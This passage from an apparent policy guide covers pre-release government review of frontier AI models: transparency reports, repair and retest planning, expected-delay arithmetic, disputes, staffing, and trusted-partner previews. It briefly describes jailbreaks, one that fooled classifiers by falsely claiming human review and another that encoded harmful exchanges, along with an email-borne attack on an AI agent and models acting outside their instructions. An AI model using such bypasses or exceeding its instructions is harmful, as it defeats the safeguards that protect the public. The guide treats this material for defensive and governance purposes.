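| Guidance for companies building on the model | AI Act | Those companies | By release in the EU |
| Summary of training content | AI Act | The public | By release in the EU |

Under SB 53, the transparency report covers basic facts such as a model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can remove details to protect national security, so they don't have to publish a classified finding from the government's review.

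A company can use much of the same material to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Anthropic combines its procedures for both in a single compliance framework and publishes a system card with each new model. The *Trust but Verify* report says that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so companies may soon have to prepare more versions of this material.

None of these documents needs an official's approval before release, so they take time to write but add no waiting period. They can still delay a launch if nobody starts them until the last test ends. In the worked calendar, the company should have full drafts by day 24, when outside red-teaming finishes, and add the retest results during the last six days.

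The California report may be due earlier than a launch team expects. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once another organisation can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a bank early access so it can secure its own systems probably counts as deployment, so the company should have the report ready when the limited preview opens. The deadline for the EU documents depends on when the model reaches the European market, which could be weeks later if the first trusted partners are all American.

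## Handling findings, overruns and staged access

The worked calendar leaves six days for small repairs and assumes that officials finish on time. But a review can end with a finding that takes weeks to fix, run past its last day, or lead to a request that only selected customers get the model at first. A company and officials can agree more easily on how to handle these problems before the review opens, when neither side has a result to defend.

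### Which tests to repeat after a repair

When officials report a problem, they should include the steps that led to it and the same test details that the company supplies with its own results, so that engineers can reproduce the problem. Which tests the company has to repeat depends on how it fixes the problem.

| What officials found | Usual repair | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A bug or wrong setting in the product around the model | Software patch | The original attack, and security tests of the part that changed |
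| Forbidden requests that the filters miss | New rules or a retrained classifier | The original attack with variations, older attacks, and a count of harmless requests now blocked |
| A weakness in how the safeguards work together | Rebuilt safeguards | All safeguard tests, including outside red-teaming |
| Harmful behaviour by the model itself | Further training | Capability and alignment tests, then a sample of safeguard tests |
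| A capability that no available safeguard contains | Narrower access | Tests of identity checks, logging and account bans |

Jailbreaks that look alike can need very different repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one that got past early classifiers by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that one, but government testers also found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack. Engineers can often tell which repair they need by applying a quick fix and then rewording the attack. If several reworded versions still work, the company should plan for restructuring, which takes longer.

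A filter is usually faster to build and test than a retrained model, but it doesn't suit every finding. If a model tends to act outside its instructions, a filter may catch some of the unauthorised actions without removing the tendency. A company can narrow access even faster, on the same day. This can protect the public while engineers work on a longer repair, but general release has to wait for it.

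### How long repairs have taken

No company appears to have published how many days it took to fix a flaw that CAISI or UK AISI found before release. The nearest cases are below, along with two in which private researchers found the flaw.

| Product | Who found the flaw | When | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biological safeguards | UK AISI | Before release, 2025 | Many repairs between May and the launches in July and August |
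| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after release, 2025 | Not disclosed |
| ChatGPT Agent, two security flaws | CAISI | After release, 2025 | One business day |
| GPT-5.6 | US officials | Limited preview, 2026 | Up to about 11 days, including talks |
| An OpenAI agent product | Zenity | After release, 2026 | Four days |
| Fable 5 | Amazon | After release, 2026 | Up to 18 days, including talks |

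The fastest repair, of two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, took one day. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers and had to do more work to show otherwise. That work may well have taken longer than the repair, so a developer should ask officials to report suspected weaknesses before they have a working attack.

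UK AISI's work on biological safeguards is a better guide to testing before a launch. It produced more than a dozen detailed reports in about three months, and UK AISI met with OpenAI about once a week. OpenAI fixed problems by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that red teams exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. New universal attacks took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

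Private researchers at Zenity found a way to send orders by email to a hidden AI agent. They told OpenAI on 4 June, and it had fixed the problem by 8 June, according to SecurityWeek. So a few days seems realistic for fixing an ordinary software flaw. A new classifier probably takes at least a week, and rebuilding safeguards probably takes longer, but there is little evidence for either estimate.

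### The expected delay from a serious finding

The average delay depends on four numbers:

- *q* is the chance of a finding serious enough to hold the launch;
- *f* is the number of days to repair it;
- *v* is the number of days to retest;
- *k* is the slack left when the company learns of the finding.

**expected extra delay = q × max(0, f + v − k)**

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious finding, a repair takes seven days, retesting takes five, and the schedule has no slack left. The expected delay is 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 days, but seven launches in ten will have no extra delay and three will be 12 days late. If a company reserves four days, those three launches will still be eight days late.

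The average is useful for estimating the total delay over many launches. For a single launch, the company should reserve time for the bad case. It can keep day 30 as its internal target, promise customers nothing earlier than day 42, and keep engineers and test environments free in between. If officials find nothing serious, it can still launch on day 30. A company that must announce an exact date in advance has a harder choice, because announcing day 42 would waste 12 days in seven launches out of ten.

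Getting results earlier reduces the delay more efficiently than a bigger reserve does. The next table uses the same chance of a finding and the same repair times. It assumes that other work ends on day 30 and that the repair doesn't take engineers away from that work.

| Company learns of the finding | Slack left | Bad case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 15 days | No delay | No delay |
| Day 23 | 7 days | 5 days | 1.5 days |
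| Day 30 | None | 12 days | 3.6 days |

A repair can also fail its retest. If a quarter of repairs do, and the second attempt takes as long as the first, about one launch in 13 will be 24 days late on a schedule with no slack.

The 30% is an assumption, since officials publish no figures, and it shouldn't include minor flaws. UK AISI's weekly reports suggest that a thorough review will almost always find something, so the company and officials need to agree in advance on which findings would delay a launch.

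### When the company disputes a finding

During the review of GPT-5.6, OpenAI defended some of the reported problems as intended behaviour. The order gives a company in that position no formal appeal. De Mooy proposes that officials explain each decision in writing and choose from a fixed list of outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of set length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. A company could ask officials to use that list without waiting for a law.

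In an October letter, Anthropic said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that a review finds seriously dangerous (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*). US senators discussed a related plan in September that would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, but it stalled before the election. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Congress must create both a competent evaluator and a legal power to act on its findings. Without that power, officials use poorly suited emergency tools, and without a good evaluator, they may restrict models for reasons that nobody has verified.

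Until there is such a law, the company's best evidence is a comparison with models already on sale. If officials report that the new model can write a particular attack, engineers should give those models the same task under the same conditions. This kind of evidence didn't prevent the order against Fable 5, but officials can check it themselves during a review.

### CAISSI's staff, money and independence

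CAISI has little spare capacity. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* gives a figure of $15 million and calls even that too little for reliable, systematic testing.

The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been acting director since. Other staff have left too. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the government had hired none of the experts it needed for decisions on model releases.

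Control of the centre is also moving towards the White House. The administration has reportedly asked the centre's staff for informal reports, and in October it planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

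The change could shorten reviews. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, so testers who report to those offices may need fewer people's agreement before clearing a model. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought the centre might gain prominence and money. But it would lose three senior people from a small staff, and critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Muting a finding would also be bad for the developer, because someone else could still discover the flaw after launch.

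The centre has stopped publishing its research. De Mooy says that within days of the order's signing, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on models. Developers therefore can't use published reports to check whether the departures have slowed its work.

### Could a queue form?

Several companies may submit models at about the same time. If officials had each of the leading November models for a full 30 days before launch, they would have been reviewing Claude Fable 5.2, both GPT-6.2 models and Gemini 4 Neon together from 19 October to 9 November. It isn't known whether they had the models for that long.

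If each of four models needs 14 days of a test team's time, one team would finish two of them by day 28, the third on day 42 and the fourth on day 56. Two teams would finish all four by day 28. A single team could also finish by day 28 if each model needed only a week, which is how long CAISI reportedly had with two earlier Claude models.

A queue could therefore form when launches cluster, but there is no sign that one has delayed a release. The NSA's role reduces the risk of delay, because the classified cyber benchmark doesn't depend only on CAISSI's budget. A shortage at CAISSI would matter more for tests of safeguards, where it has the most experience.

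The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so officials can ask each one when it expects to submit a model. A developer should give officials that date about two months ahead and ask them to name a test team. If they can't name one a month before the review opens, the developer should offer to start earlier or ask which tests they will drop.

### What happens on day 31

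No public source specifies what happens if officials haven't finished by day 31. The order limits how long they have access but doesn't cover late reviews. According to De Mooy, the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires. Press accounts of the August framework don't specify whether it addresses these questions.

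OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that, under a future system of compulsory testing, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff, hardware or time. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the testing requirement would have force only if CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Like OpenAI, De Mooy wants release to be the default, but she would let the government continue a restriction if it named its legal authority and gave its reasons.

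Under the present order, a company can legally go ahead on day 31 unless officials use some other power to stop it. Whether it should depends on why the review is late. If officials only have tests left to run, the company can release the model to trusted partners as planned and let officials continue testing during the preview. The partners lose no time, and officials still get their results before general release. If officials have credible signs of a serious flaw, the company should keep the model from partners too until its engineers have tried to reproduce the problem.

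Companies often agree to give regulators extra time when they expect to deal with them again, as they do in merger reviews. An AI developer that agrees should get a written end date and a list of the remaining tests. It should ask for that list on day 20, while there is still time to add people or drop less important tests.

### Choosing trusted partners

The order lets developers and the government choose partners together. It also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to make it easier for certain organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These examples are the clearest public clues about whom officials might favour. In August, De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access and found no published criteria for choosing them.

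Secret criteria make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. A policy memo featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* calls for published criteria. In the meantime, a developer can protect itself by recording why it proposed each partner and every name that officials add or remove.

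When choosing who gets early access to a model, the usefulness of the group should count for more than its size. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that, according to Google, early testing of Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, which earlier frontier models had missed. The software's supplier could protect all those hospitals with one patch, while a single hospital could do little more than report the flaw. Giving access to a few suppliers may therefore protect more people than giving it to many of their customers.

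Partners also have to keep the model secure. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets organisations, restricts access to approved teams and forbids partners from sharing or reselling it.

### Ending the partner stage

Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before widening access. That is a sensible purpose for a preview, but Google gave no date for public release, so it was unclear when the preview would end.

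The decision to end a preview should rest on evidence from the version the public will get. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a launch in which vetted partners can use the model without its guardrails. Such partners can show how well the model finds flaws, but not whether the public version's guardrails work. Their good behaviour is also little guide to what strangers will try. Some testers therefore need to attack the public version during the preview.

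A reasonable exit test would have four parts:

- engineers have repaired every serious finding, and retests confirm the repairs;
- testers have spent an agreed number of days attacking the public version without finding a new universal jailbreak;
- the company has rehearsed detecting misuse and banning an account;
- software suppliers have had an agreed number of days to patch the flaws that partners reported.

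The last part sets a number of days because suppliers can take months to finish patching, and one slow supplier shouldn't control the launch.

The company also needs an end date for the preview. Officials may take the blame for an attack that follows general release, but few people will blame them for another week of preview. Partners who enjoy a head start over competitors have little reason to ask for an end either. Without an end date, the preview could continue for as long as testers keep finding flaws. The exit test is still necessary, because with only a date the company could release a dangerous model.

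A workable agreement would set both an end date and an exit test for the preview. For example, a preview that opens on day 30 could end on day 44 unless the model has failed a named part of the exit test. Officials could then extend it by seven days at a time, with a written reason for each extension. GPT-5.6's preview began with only a promise of wider access within weeks, so customers couldn't plan around it.

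### Defenders' gains and other customers' losses

A two-week preview gives defenders up to two weeks to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the same model. The benefit probably shrinks as the preview goes on. Suppose partners report 40 serious flaws in the first week, 15 in the second and five in the third. Each week delays ordinary customers' access by another seven days, so the third is much harder to justify. A weekly count of new flaws would help both sides decide whether to extend the preview.

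Excluded customers may have to postpone projects, and TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to plan for possible review delays. De Mooy expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose the most, because they have no standing to negotiate for access. Some of them also do defensive security work, such as a small company that protects local businesses but is not on any access list.

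Many customers also wait because of abilities they will never use. Google designed Argon partly for legal and financial work, and a law firm analysing contracts doesn't need help with hacking. The fairest solution is often to release a version that refuses advanced security tasks and keep the less restricted one for partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Testers must first show that the refusals work reliably, but defenders can then keep their special access without delaying everyone else's.

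### Failures to watch for

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A serious finding arrives in the last days | No preliminary results by day 15 | Ask for suspected weaknesses at once, and keep engineers free after the review |
| A patch stops only one version of an attack | Reworded attacks still work | Rebuild the safeguard, and narrow access in the meantime |
| Further training makes the model more dangerous | Cyber scores rise after the repair | Return to the earlier version, or arrange a retest by officials |
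| The two sides can't agree on a finding | The report omits the version or settings | Run the test together, and compare the result with older models |
| Submissions form a queue | Officials can't name a test team a month ahead | Start earlier, or agree on which tests matter most |
| The review passes day 30 | Officials can't list the remaining tests on day 20 | Begin the partner stage if nothing serious has turned up, and put any extension in writing |
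| Another agency objects just before launch | It hasn't seen the preliminary results | Ask officials to brief every agency involved by day 20 |
| A partner shares its access | Logins from people outside the approved team | Suspend that partner, and keep the others |
| Preview results don't apply to the public version | Partners use only the model with fewer safeguards | Give some testers the public version |
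| The preview has no end | Officials won't agree to a date or an exit test | Settle both before the first partner gets access |
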